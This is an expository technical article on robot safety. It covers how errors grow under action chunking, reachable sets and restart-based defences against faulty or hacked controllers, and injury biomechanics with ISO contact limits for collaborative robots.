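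To test this, Zeng and colleagues replaced the human experts with programs that responded only to the current situation. In all four simulated tasks, the policies trained on these programs did best when they read the sensors at every step or nearly every step. If wrong feedback had been the main problem, reading the sensors that often should have produced the worst results. Policies trained on human demonstrations also did better with short chunks once they had a long enough memory, which was 16 to 20 frames in a furniture assembly task.

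Compounding error did matter when training data was scarce. With 100 demonstrations of the furniture task, even the policy that copied a program without memory did best with chunks of four commands. With 200 or more, the effect was small. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this could explain Zhang and colleagues' result on Tool Hang, which used 50 to 100 demonstrations from an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time.

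### Goyal's measurements

Success rates combine all these effects, so they can't show whether the plant shrinks errors. Goyal's October 2026 preprint, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured this directly in twelve simulated manipulation tasks.

Starting from a moment in a recorded run, Goyal adds a random error to the hand's movement in one command and replays the remaining commands unchanged. The error is about the size of the policy's usual errors. Eight repetitions with different random errors give a fitted average rate at which the deviation grows or shrinks. The state counts as stable if this rate would at least halve the deviation over 24 steps, and as unstable if it would at least double it. States with rates in between, or with rates that vary too much between repetitions, are unresolved.

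These are the results for states from the demonstrations in four of the tasks. The last column repeats the analysis over only eight steps.

| Task | Stable | Unresolved | Unstable | Unstable over 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 0.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Tool Hang | 1.4% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Coffee machine | 5.5% | 76.1% | 18.4% | 42.0% |
| Opening a cabinet | 1.2% | 95.6% | 3.2% | 74.4% |

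Over 24 steps, the coffee task had the largest stable share of the twelve tasks. Results were similar in states that the policies reached by themselves, so the policies weren't simply sending long chunks where the plant was most stable.

The window makes such a difference because deviations usually grow quickly at first and then level off. Suppose a deviation grows 2.1-fold in eight steps and then stops growing. It counts as unstable over eight steps but as unresolved over 24, because the flat part lowers the fitted rate, even though the robot is still 2.1 times as far off course as it was at the start. Any figure for the share of unstable states is therefore hard to interpret unless the window is also reported.

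Stable states remained rare in both windows. In the shorter one, they made up at most 6.8% of any sample.

Goyal also let the policies read the sensors and choose a new command at every step after the error. This often stopped the deviation from growing but rarely shrank it. There were almost no states where the deviation grew in open loop and clearly shrank with feedback. Goyal suggests that policies need explicit training in recovery, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings about noise.

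### The unresolved majority

Most states were unresolved because their rates were small, not because the measurements were noisy. In the lifting task, 78% of states had rates too close to zero to pass the threshold. In each task, 90 to 99% of the states that passed it also had a clear direction over 24 steps.

Unresolved rates can still lead to very different outcomes. The threshold corresponds to values of $r$ in the error recursion between about 0.97 and 1.03. If those rates continued for 100 steps, with an error of 0.01 in every command, the deviation would be about 0.33 at the lower value of $r$ and 5.8 at the higher. The typical fitted rates were slightly positive in every task. So it would be wrong to count the unresolved states as either stable or dangerous. Most are probably close to neutral, as one would expect if each command is a displacement and nothing pulls the arm or the object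 back.

The twofold threshold is also a choice. Lowering it to 1.5 raises the stable share to as much as 12.5%, but unstable states still outnumber stable ones in every sample.

The study has other limits. It has one author and uses only simulated arms, whose friction and contact forces may differ from those of real ones. It tracks the effect of a single error, but a real policy keeps making new ones. A state that magnifies an error over 24 steps may also lead to a state that shrinks it, for example when a part slides into its hole. Because Goyal measures the arm together with its motor loops, the results don't show how the mechanics alone would affect errors.

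Even so, the measurements weaken the explanation that chunking helps mainly because the plant is stable. Zhang and colleagues' theorem still holds for plants that meet its condition, but most of the states that Goyal tested don't clearly meet it. Across the three robomimic tasks that both Goyal and Lazzati and colleagues studied, errors typically grew fastest on Tool Hang, where chunking also raised the success rate most. If stability were the main reason for the gain, one would expect the gain to be smallest there. However, three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and Tool Hang had the most room for improvement.

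### Tests on real robots

Zeng and colleagues also trained a real two-armed robot to tip a single pill out of a bottle and to slip a piece of paper into a bag barely larger than the paper. Policies that saw two frames did best with chunks of eight commands, while policies that saw eight frames did best with chunks of two and succeeded more often. In both tasks, the robot had to react to things it couldn't predict, such as when the first pill would fall. Each combination of memory and chunk length had only 20 trials, so a measured success rate of 50% could be off by about 20 percentage points either way.

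Lazzati and colleagues report that random delays matched chunking's performance on real robots as well. This result, like those of Zeng and colleagues, supports an explanation other than the plant's stability, but success rates don't measure how fast errors grow.

An experimenter could use a version of Goyal's method to test whether a real arm recovers from one wrong command. The arm would start from the same position many times and repeat one recorded sequence of commands, with a single command altered in half of the runs, while cameras tracked the hand and the object. Unaltered runs would also differ slightly because friction and contact vary, so the altered command would have to produce a deviation larger than that spread to be detectable. Repeating the test with the joint control loops made less stiff would help to show how much of any recovery came from the motors and how much from the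 mechanics.

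## How far can a faulty or hostile controller push a machine before it is stopped?

Goyal's experiments altered one command at a time, by about as much as a policy usually errs. But a software fault can leave a motor at full power, and an attacker who breaks into a robot's computer can choose every command it sends. The only physical limits are then how hard the motors can push and how drag, springs and weight affect the resulting motion.

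Control engineers describe these limits with the reachable set, which contains every state the controller could bring the machine to within a certain time, given the motors' limits. If the set contains no dangerous state, the machine is safe for that long whatever the controller does.

### A cart at full power

Take the 10 kg cart from the first section again, with a drag of 20 newtons for each metre per second of speed, and give it a motor that can push with up to 20 newtons in either direction. Its speed $v$ obeys

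$$10\,\dot v = u - 20\,v, \qquad |u| \le 20$$

At 1 metre per second the drag equals the motor's full force, so no command can make the cart go faster. Suppose the cart starts at rest and the motor pushes at full force for one second, then switches off. The table compares this cart with one that has no drag.

| | With drag | Without drag |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after one second | 0.86 m/s | 2 m/s |
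| Distance in that second | 0.57 m | 1 m |
| Distance coasted afterwards | 0.43 m | no limit |
| Top speed if the fault continues | 1 m/s | no limit |

With drag, the cart travels exactly one metre in total. It starts and ends at rest, so drag must remove all the momentum the motor supplied. The motor supplied 20 newton-seconds, and drag removes 20 for every metre travelled. Each further second of the fault therefore adds another metre. If the cart was already at top speed when the fault began, it goes half a metre further.

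The cart without drag keeps rolling until something brakes it. If a working controller takes over after one second and brakes with the same motor, the cart needs another second and another metre to stop.

The reachable set also shows which positions and speeds can occur together. After one second, the cart with drag can be up to 57 centimetres from its start, but it can be at rest only if it is within 43 centimetres of its start.

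### Pushing in time with a spring

When a spring pulls the cart back to its resting place, a controller can move it farther by reversing its full force in time with the swings than by pushing steadily in one direction. Suppose the cart is attached to a post by a spring of 200 newtons per metre, and its wheels are oiled until the drag is only 4.5 newtons for each metre per second of speed. A steady push of 20 newtons holds the cart 10 centimetres from its resting place. Reversing that push at the end of every swing can eventually move it 1.27 metres, about 12.7 times as far.

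Let $d$ be the steady deflection, here 10 centimetres, and let $q$ be the fraction of a swing's size that survives to the other side. When the cart is at distance $A$ on one side and the motor starts to push toward the other, the cart swings about a point $d$ beyond the middle. It starts at a distance of $A + d$ from that point and overshoots it by $q(A+d)$. The next swing therefore reaches

$$A' = d + q(A + d)$$

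and the swings stop growing when

$$A = d\,\frac{1+q}{1-q}$$

This cart has a damping ratio of 0.05, so its drag is 5% of the minimum needed to prevent overshoot. This makes $q$ equal to 0.854, which gives the factor of 12.7. After five swings, or about three and a half seconds, the cart is more than halfway to the limit. At the limit, the spring stores about 160 joules, compared with 1 joule under the steady push.

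An engineer who tested this cart by holding each command steady would badly underestimate what a hostile controller could do. More drag greatly reduces the factor, to 2.9 at the original 20 newtons per metre per second and to 1 when there is enough drag to prevent overshoot.

The attack doesn't require a model of the machine, because the controller only has to push in whichever direction the cart is moving. A non-hostile controller can do the same by accident if its corrections arrive a quarter of a cycle late, which is about a third of a second for this cart.

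### Motor limits that exclude danger

For a machine with many joints, the exact reachable set is usually impractical to compute. Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, instead calculate an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse, that is certain to contain it. Their plant moves in steps:

$$x_{k+1} = Fx_k + Gu_k, \qquad u_i^2 \le \gamma_i$$

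Here $x$ is the state, $F$ and $G$ are matrices that describe the plant, and $\gamma_i$ is the square of motor $i$'s limit. The method measures the size of the state by $V = x^{\mathsf T}Px$, where the matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's shape. It looks for a $P$, and a number $a$ between 0 and 1, such that every step satisfies

$$V_{k+1} \le a\,V_k + (1-a)\sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{\gamma_i}$$

Each term of the sum is at most 1, so with $m$ motors the sum is at most $m$. The right-hand side is then a weighted average of $V_k$ and a number no larger than $m$, so if $V$ starts at zero, it never exceeds $m$, whatever the commands.

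The method can also be used in reverse: a designer lists the dangerous states, and an optimisation program finds the largest motor limits that keep the ellipsoid clear of them. Because the ellipsoid is larger than the reachable set, these limits may be stricter than safety requires. Kafash and colleagues ran 10,000 random simulations of a small example with two motors, and the simulated states came close to filling the ellipsoid.

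How much the motors must be limited depends on how much the designer rules out. In that example, excluding one dangerous region cut the two motor limits by 3% and 28%. Excluding a second region as well cut them by 53% and 72%.

The method can't help a plant that is unstable by itself, because its reachable set has no outer limit, however weak the motors are.

The main test simulated a convoy of three vehicles travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, one metre apart. Each vehicle had a cruise control that used its own radar, and it also received acceleration commands by radio. An attacker could replace the radio commands. When these commands were limited to about 1 metre per second squared, an attack made the vehicles oscillate until two collided. The method lowered the limits to about 0.2, and the same attack no longer caused a collision. According to the calculation, no other false radio command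 could cause one either.

Limiting the acceleration made the vehicles take longer to reach the desired speed, though Kafash and colleagues give no figure for the delay. An acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared is also far too weak for an emergency stop, so hard braking would have to come from the vehicle's own controls. The guarantee already depends on those controls, because Kafash and colleagues assume in their model that each vehicle's radar-based cruise control keeps working. The result shows that a designer can safely give an untrusted controller a small share of a vehicle's acceleration, but not that the vehicle is safe if an attacker takes over the rest.

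### Sharing the motors with an attacker

In *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2019) study an attacker who adds false commands to those of a sound controller. The attacker uses a share $\alpha$ of the motors' range and the defender uses the rest.

The simplest case has one error, which the plant multiplies by $\rho$ at each step, and a motor with a limit of $U$. Even if the defender has just removed the error completely, the attacker can create a new one of size $\alpha U$. One step later the plant has turned it into $\rho\alpha U$, and the defender can cancel at most $(1-\alpha)U$. On an unstable plant the defender therefore falls further and further behind if

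$$\alpha > \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

Trodden and colleagues prove that the same condition is enough in systems with many state variables, if the fastest-growing error doesn't oscillate. For the one-metre upright rod with ten commands a second, $\rho$ is 1.37, so an attacker with 42% of the motor's range can make it fall whatever the defender does. With two commands a second, 17% is enough. The attacker may need even less, because the true threshold in the researchers' numerical examples was sometimes lower than the formula's value.

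On a stable plant, the share of the range an attacker needs depends on how large the error can grow before it becomes dangerous. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9 and the machine can tolerate an error five times as large as the motor's full push in one step. By the corresponding formula for stable plants, the attacker needs 75% of the range. If the machine can tolerate ten times that push, even the whole range isn't enough.

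### Time bought by inertia

Many useful machines need motors strong enough to do damage, so their reachable sets contain dangerous states. But mass and heat capacity delay the machine's arrival at those states, so a person or another system may have time to restore control.

In *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues propose building control systems around this delay, an approach they call bounded-time recovery. After each new fault, the system may send wrong commands for at most $R$ seconds before it must work correctly again. Aircraft suit the approach because their control systems already cope with turbulence, and a short malfunction won't push the plane outside the conditions in which it can fly.

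The right value of $R$ depends on what has to happen after control returns. Suppose the cart is one metre from a wall. With drag, it can withstand one second of the worst command, because it then coasts to a stop by itself. Without drag, a fault that lasts $T$ seconds carries it $T^2$ metres, and braking takes the same distance again, for a total of $2T^2$. The controller therefore has to recover within 0.71 seconds.

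An attacker who controls several of a machine's computers can make them send wrong commands one after another, each for $R$ seconds before the machine recovers. If the machine tolerates $D$ seconds of wrong commands in total and the attacker may control up to $f$ computers, Chen and colleagues advise setting $R$ to $D/f$. With $f = 4$, the cart with drag would have a quarter of a second for each recovery.

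One proposed system prepares a work schedule in advance for every combination of failed computers. While the machine runs, the computers check one another's outputs. A computer that detects a fault sends the others evidence they can verify, because a hostile computer might make false accusations. They then all switch to the matching schedule. The proposal was a design sketch without experiments.

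Gandhi, Roth and colleagues later built a version for computers that crash, described in *Bounded-time recovery for distributed real-time systems*. Crashes are easier to handle because a crashed computer sends nothing, while a hostile one can send false but plausible messages. They state that physical systems commonly tolerate wrong commands for tens or hundreds of microseconds. Some of the machines below tolerate them for thousands of times as long, so a designer has to work out the time for each machine.

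### Restarting before the machine is in danger

A computer can often remove an intruder's software by restarting from a clean copy, but it is hard to restart soon enough and to keep the intruder from blocking the restart. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a separate timer forces the restarts.

After each restart, the computer loads its software from read-only memory and keeps its network connections off. A simple safety controller steadies the machine while a second program works out how long the machine could survive the worst possible commands. The program sets the timer to this time, and the timer accepts only one setting per restart. The computer switches on its connections and starts the main controller only after the timer is set. When the time is up, the timer restarts the computer, whatever its software is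 doing.

Let $\delta$ be the time until the next restart and $T_r$ the time the restart takes. The motors carry out the last command throughout the restart, so the machine may be under hostile control for $\delta + T_r$. The program accepts a value of $\delta$ if it meets three conditions:

1. No sequence of commands can bring the machine into a dangerous state within $\delta + T_r$.
2. From every state the machine could be in at that moment, the safety controller can steer it for a further set period without entering a dangerous state.
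3. By the end of that period, the machine is in a state from which the safety controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

At the restart, a machine must be undamaged and still able to recover. A helicopter that is falling fast, for example, may be undamaged but too low for its motors to stop the fall.

Restarting the computer uses up some of the available time. One metre from the wall, the cart without drag tolerates 0.71 seconds of hostile control. If the computer needs 0.39 seconds to restart, the main controller can run for only 0.32 seconds at a time. Thirty centimetres from the wall, there is no acceptable $\delta$, so the safety controller has to back the cart away before the main controller can start.

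Abdi and colleagues applied the method to a laboratory helicopter with two fans and to a simulated warehouse. The helicopter had to keep its fans off the surface below it, and the warehouse had to stay between 20 and 30 °C. They also estimated availability, the share of time the main controller is running.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time between restarts | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
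| Time to restart | 0.39 s | 10 s (assumed) |
| Availability | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The warehouse's controller can run unguarded for an hour and 44 minutes because even full heating warms the air slowly. The helicopter's 1.23 seconds is the best case, and the time is shorter near the surface or during descent. The availability figures are estimates rather than measurements of a working day. The researchers calculated them as averages, giving more weight to the conditions they expected to be most common.

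The researchers then attacked the real helicopter in three ways. One attack stopped the main controller, another fed it false sensor readings, and the third and harshest switched off the fans as soon as the main controller started after each restart. The helicopter never hit the surface, but under the harshest attack it spent most of its time restarting or recovering and made no progress along its path.

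### Resetting several times a second

Arroyo, Ibn Ziad and colleagues tried a simpler approach in *YOLO*, with no safety controller. They reset the computer at fixed intervals and relied on the machine's inertia to carry it through each reset. The software also changed some of its internal details at random after each one, so an attack that worked once might not work again.

The researchers tested the resets on a motorcycle engine and a quadcopter. The engine's computer restarted in about 20 milliseconds, and the engine tolerated resets as often as every 125 milliseconds, although it was running without a load. The quadcopter's computer took about 1.5 seconds to restart, and the quadcopter often crashed during the restart. The researchers then had the computer restore a saved copy of its memory instead, which took 3 milliseconds. The quadcopter then flew steadily with a reset every second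 but began to oscillate when resets came more often.

These experiments show that a machine can tolerate regular resets, but not that the resets stop an attack. An attacker who controls the quadcopter for the full second between resets could switch off its rotors. The quadcopter would fall nearly five metres in that time and be moving at almost 10 metres per second. At low altitude, resetting every second is too infrequent to prevent a crash. The approach is more useful against attackers who need longer than a second to break in.

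Frequent restarts can even increase the chance of damage. Abdi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an attack is most likely to succeed either soon after the computer starts or much later. Restarting at short intervals keeps the computer in the early period, so for a long time the total chance of damage is higher than it would be without restarts.

Some machines need constant control. Arroyo and colleagues suggest giving such machines several computers and resetting them in turn. They mention that the Boeing 787 adopted staggered resets after engineers found a software error that could reset all its flight control computers at once.

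### Robots with slow computers

A robot that runs a lot of software may take far longer to restart than it can safely go without control. Li, Wang and Zhang, in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), measured this for the Jackal, a small wheeled robot, by running its real control software in a simulated environment. If recovery took more than 0.2 seconds, the robot strayed more than 40 centimetres from its path. Restarting the program took 3.56 seconds, and restarting the whole computer took 87.3 seconds. In 87.3 seconds, the cart with drag would roll about 87 metres if its motor kept carrying out a full-force command.

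Their method, Gecko, avoids the restart. It divides the control software into isolated parts. When it detects an attack, it identifies the part that received the harmful input, replaces that part with a simpler version, and restores the program's memory from a clean copy. It also blocks changes to the settings of the sensors and motors, since setting them up again would take several seconds. In tests on a simulated drone, the simulated Jackal and a real robot arm, the software still met more than 80% of its deadlines during an attack.

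Unlike timed restarts, Gecko works only if something detects the attack. Li and colleagues assume a detector that flags when a program's instructions run in an impossible order or its data change unexpectedly. A learned policy that sends a wrong command because it has misread a camera image would not trigger this detector, since the program is running as its designers wrote it.

Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, compare such designs by how long the machine can safely remain in each condition, such as under attack, restarting or under a safety controller. One of these designs, BFT++, runs several deliberately different copies of the controller, so that an attack that works on one copy crashes another. The crash triggers a repair from a backup. In the worst case, the crash and the repair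 take two control cycles each, or 80 milliseconds in total at 50 cycles a second. In that time, the cart without drag would move less than a centimetre from rest. But an attack that crashes none of the copies would not trigger the repair.

### What the guarantees assume

All these calculations need a correct model of the machine and its surroundings, and a small change in either can invalidate them. On a floor that slopes by 5 degrees, gravity pulls the 10 kg cart downhill with about 8.5 newtons, which raises its top speed from 1 to 1.43 metres per second. More seriously, the cart keeps rolling at 0.43 metres per second when the motor switches off, instead of coasting to a stop. Picking up a heavy load or moving onto a polished floor also changes a robot's reachable set.

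The designer also has to list the dangerous states. That was easy for the warehouse, which has one temperature range, and for the helicopter, which has one surface to avoid. In a kitchen, whether a given arm position is dangerous depends on where people are standing and what the robot is holding.

Recovery also depends on trustworthy sensors. The safety controller in Abdi and colleagues' design uses sensor readings to decide when the machine is safe, and their guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker can jam the sensors. They could reasonably trust a few angle sensors on a helicopter. But if a household robot's safety controller relied on a neural network to locate people, the part of the system that is supposed to be reliable would be subject to the network's errors.

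Finally, the software must not be able to override the limits and timers that restrain it. If a motor limit is only a number in the main computer's memory, an intruder who controls that computer can change it. Abdi and colleagues put their timer on a separate chip for this reason. A motor that is too weak to exceed the limit is safer still, but it restricts the robot even when the controller is working well.

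Restarting removes software that an intruder has added, but it reloads the same learned policy, which will make the same mistake in the same situation. The three conditions still protect the machine, because they allow for any command and return control to the safety controller after every restart. However, the robot may keep restarting without getting any work done, like the helicopter under the harshest attack, until someone corrects the policy or the situation changes.

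## Do soft, light and low-energy robots cause less injury?

A robot can hit someone even if its controller recovers from an error within a second. How much the blow hurts depends on the robot's speed, the mass behind the contact, the stiffness and shape of the surfaces, and whether the person can move away. Designers try to reduce the harm with low gearing, springs in the joints, padding and limits on energy, though each of these measures does little in some collisions.

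### The force of a blow

Engineers usually model a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One is the robot's effective mass $m_R$, the share of its inertia that a person would feel at the point of contact. The other, $m_H$, is the effective mass of the body part the robot hits. The spring has stiffness $k$ and represents the flesh and bone that the collision compresses.

The force peaks when the spring is most compressed. By then the robot has slowed down and the body part has sped up until they move together. Conservation of momentum gives their common speed, and the missing kinetic energy is in the spring. For a robot that arrives at speed $v$, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive

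$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

so the peak force is $F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$.

For a typical adult, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives the forehead an effective mass of 4.4 kg and a stiffness of 150,000 newtons per metre, and the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. A robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, moving at 1 metre per second, therefore hits the forehead with a force of about 560 newtons and the chest with about 300 newtons.

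Doubling the speed doubles the force, but doubling the arm's mass raises the force on the forehead by only 16%, because the head moves away from the blow. Even a robot of unlimited mass would exert only 45% more force than the 4 kg arm. But if the head is against a wall, it can't move away, so $\mu$ equals the robot's whole effective mass and the force keeps rising with the square root of that mass.

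### Mass behind a gearbox

Most robot motors spin fast and push weakly, so a gearbox trades speed for torque. With a gear ratio of $N$, the rotor turns $N$ times as fast as the joint. If the rotor's inertia is $J$ and the joint turns at $\omega$, the rotor's energy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}J(N\omega)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(N^2J)\,\omega^2$$

and the joint behaves as if it carried an extra inertia of $N^2J$. A rotor of 0.0001 kg m² behind a 100:1 gear acts as 1 kg m² at the joint. Half a metre along the arm, that feels like 4 kg (the inertia divided by the distance squared), although the rotor itself may weigh a few hundred grams.

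With a 10:1 gear, the same rotor would add only 0.04 kg. The motor would need ten times the torque to do the same work, so it would have to be larger, but even a rotor with ten times the inertia would add only 0.4 kg. Low gearing also makes a joint easier to push back by hand, which helps someone trapped by the robot.

*Motor Physics* (2024), a blog post by an employee of 1X, which makes humanoids for homes, illustrates the effect with a wheel that carries 3 joules. Splitting the wheel into two halves and making one drive the other through a 10:1 gear raises the energy to 150 joules, with the same output speed and total mass. The principle is right, but the faster half has 1,200 times the inertia of the rotor above, so the numbers are far from those of a typical robot joint. The post also assumes that all this energy goes into the collision, but the share that does depends on how long the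 contact lasts.

### Crash tests with a dummy

*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes tests that Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center ran on a 14 kg robot arm at a car crash-test centre. The arm struck a dummy at 0.2 to 2 metres per second, with an effective mass of about 4 kg. The team rated the impacts with measures from car testing, including the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which combines how sharply the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts. European car testers treat HIC values up to 650 as very low risk.

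All the measures fell in the lowest quarter of the safest range. The arm then hit a volunteer on the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second, and on the head at up to 1.5 metres per second, without causing injury.

The researchers also tested industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg against a simplified dummy head. The two heaviest produced almost the same HIC at speeds up to 2 metres per second, as the collision model predicts. At 3.7 metres per second, the heaviest produced an HIC of 246, which corresponds to a 3.6% chance of serious head injury.

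These results don't mean that a two-tonne robot is safe, because HIC was designed to detect life-threatening head injuries in car crashes. Under the researchers' deliberately cautious assumptions, a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 metre per second could break most facial bones. The researchers concluded that contact force is a better guide to robot injuries than HIC.

### Springs in the joints

A series elastic joint has a spring between the motor and the limb. A variable-stiffness joint can also change the spring's stiffness, so the arm can be soft during fast movements and stiff during precise work. Designers hoped that the spring would stop the motor's inertia from adding to the force of a collision. Two influential studies from 2004 supported this idea with calculations of the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), but Haddadin and colleagues report that both used the wrong unit for acceleration.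 Because HIC raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, using metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity makes the result about 300 times too large.

In the crash tests, the force on the dummy's head lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds. The joint torque rose after most of that time had passed, so the motor's inertia hardly contributed to the first impact. The arm had no added springs, but its gears and torque sensors flexed enough to decouple the motor from the limb. When Haddadin and colleagues simulated the impact with three joint stiffnesses, all at or below the real arm's, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) was 28.8 every time.

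Detecting the collision didn't help either. Even with an ideally fast signal, the motors couldn't remove energy quickly enough to change the injury measures.

This finding applies to hard contact with fairly light arms. In the collision model, contact lasts $\pi\sqrt{\mu/k}$, which for the 4 kg arm is about 12 milliseconds on the forehead and 38 milliseconds on the chest. The researchers expect softer joints to help more on soft body parts, where contact lasts long enough for the joint's torque to build up. They also note that a very stiff, heavy industrial robot does not separate motor from limb in this way.

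A spring can also make the robot more dangerous, because it stores energy and can release it faster than the motor supplied it. A motor with torque $\tau$ can wind a spring of stiffness $k_s$ until it stores energy $\tau^2/2k_s$, so the same motor can store more energy in a softer spring. A motor with a torque of 40 newton-metres can store 2 joules in a joint spring of 400 newton-metres per radian, and 8 joules in one of 100. If the moving part of the arm is equivalent to a 1 kg mass half a metre from the joint, the softer spring can accelerate it to 4 metres per second in 0.08 seconds. A motor limited to 50 watts would take twice as long to deliver the same energy.

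Haddadin and colleagues therefore argue that in the worst case a springy joint may be more dangerous than a stiff one. The controller must avoid winding up and releasing the spring near people, which offers little protection if the controller fails. The springs do protect the robot by reducing the load on its gears in a fast collision.

### Padding

Padding works during the first impact because it lies between the two masses. If the padding has stiffness $k_p$, the contact's total stiffness becomes $kk_p/(k+k_p)$. A pad with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre cuts the force of a blow to the forehead to a quarter, from about 1,120 to 280 newtons when the 4 kg arm arrives at 2 metres per second. The pad has to compress by 2.8 centimetres, and a thinner one would flatten completely and stop cushioning the blow.

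The same pad reduces the force on the chest by less than half, because the chest is already soft. Haddadin and colleagues recommend soft coverings for hard impacts, where neither softer joints nor collision detection had made a difference. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) uses a more severe test from motorcycle clothing, in which a 5 kg weight falls one metre onto the material. The impact delivers 49 joules, about six times the energy of the 4 kg arm moving at 2 metres per second.

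### When the person can't move away

Haddadin and colleagues simulated collisions at 2 metres per second between robots and a head that couldn't move. Each robot braked as hard as it could after contact.

| Robot's weight | Force on upper jaw | Force on forehead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 1.2 kN | 3.5 kN |
| 54 kg | 2.2 kN | 6.9 kN |
| 235 kg | 5.1 kN | 16.3 kN |
| 2,350 kg | 23.6 kN | 86.3 kN |

By their criteria, all these blows break the bone except the lightest robot's blow to the forehead. The highest figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the model is invalid once a bone breaks. Still, mass now makes a very large difference. At 1 metre per second, the lightest robot caused none of the injuries they examined.

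A slow arm can also crush someone if it straightens against them. Suppose an arm has two half-metre links and an elbow motor that produces up to 50 newton-metres of torque. With the elbow bent 60 degrees from straight, the arm pushes along its length with at most 200 newtons. At 10 degrees from straight, it can push with about 1,150 newtons, and in theory the force rises without limit as the arm straightens. Low weight doesn't prevent this, and neither does a soft joint if the controller keeps increasing the torque to reach its target.

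Collision detection helps prevent crushing injuries because the force builds up slowly. In simulation, it stopped the 14 kg arm before the force reached 660 newtons, the jaw's breaking point. Low speed, low mass and padding therefore protect against a sudden blow, while weak motors or a reliable stop protect against crushing.

### Contact limits in the ISO standards

The current standards for industrial robots are ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, both revised in 2025. Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of ISO 10218-2 keeps the same contact limits as an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) notes that the revision added requirements for cybersecurity, including protection against unauthorised access to networked robots.

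The limits come mainly from a University of Mainz study of when contact begins to hurt. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, the researchers slowly pressed a small plunger against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. For contact shorter than half a second, ISO doubles the permitted force on most body parts, but not on the face.

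The table gives some of the force limits, with the top speeds that the collision model allows for the 4 kg arm. For a trapped body part, the top speed is based on the sustained limit and the assumption that the body part can't move, as Zanella and colleagues recommend.

| Body part | Sustained force | Brief force | Top speed, free to move | Top speed, trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | none | none | 0.12 m/s |
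| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.93 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 1.39 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 1.42 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Thigh | 220 N | 440 N | 1.01 m/s | 0.49 m/s |

Separate limits apply to pressure, so a narrow edge has to move more slowly than a flat surface. Because the limits mark the onset of pain, a robot can exceed them without injuring anyone. The arm that hit a volunteer's chest at 2.7 metres per second was moving at almost three times the speed limit in the table.

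Estimating the robot's effective mass is another source of error. ISO's simple rule takes half the mass of the robot's moving parts and adds the full mass of its load. Zanella and colleagues note that this estimate is often too cautious, but in some arm positions it is too low, and the resulting speed limit may then be unsafe.

A robot also needs reliable equipment to stay within the limits. DGUV advises that such robots normally need safety-rated speed monitoring, and position monitoring that can keep the arm away from the head and neck.

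The biomechanical thresholds are being revised. The revision began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry from the German standards body DIN.

None of this covers a robot in a family home. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the first part excludes consumer products for domestic use and service robots for the public. The second part excludes places open to the public or to non-working adults (ISO, 2025). A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots. These exclusions matter in practice because the pain study tested no children. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, June 2026) describes a humanoid that was filmed accidentally kicking a child in the chest.

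### An energy budget for the controller

Light limbs and padding reduce the harm a given movement can do. Passivity-based control limits the energy behind the movement. It makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected its hand to a target. A spring with fixed stiffness and a fixed target can return only the energy it has stored, but a controller that changes either one can add more. If the hand is 10 centimetres from its target and the controller raises the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 newtons per metre, the virtual spring gains 4 joules, which the motors can then deliver. A chest that absorbs about 1.6 joules reaches ISO's force limit for brief contact.

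An energy tank is a number in the robot's software that keeps account of this added energy. The version in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) works as follows:

1. The designer sets the tank's starting level $E$ and a power limit $P_{\max}$.
2. At each control step of length $\Delta t$, the software multiplies the force the policy asks for by the hand's speed. This gives the power $p$ of the command.
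3. It multiplies the command by the largest factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies

$$\gamma \le \frac{P_{\max}}{p} \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma \le \frac{E}{p\,\Delta t}$$

4. It subtracts the energy used, $\gamma p\,\Delta t$, from the tank.

Suppose the tank holds 2 joules, the power limit is 5 watts, and the policy commands a force of 20 newtons while the hand moves at 0.5 metres per second. That would deliver 10 watts, so the software halves the force. If the policy keeps commanding 20 newtons at that speed, the tank is empty after 0.4 seconds and $\gamma$ falls to zero, which reduces the policy's force to zero.

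The arm may keep moving after that moment until friction or another controller slows it, and something else has to hold it up against gravity. In this version $p$ is always positive, so braking also uses up the budget. The policy can't brake once the tank is empty, so the robot needs a separate way to stop.

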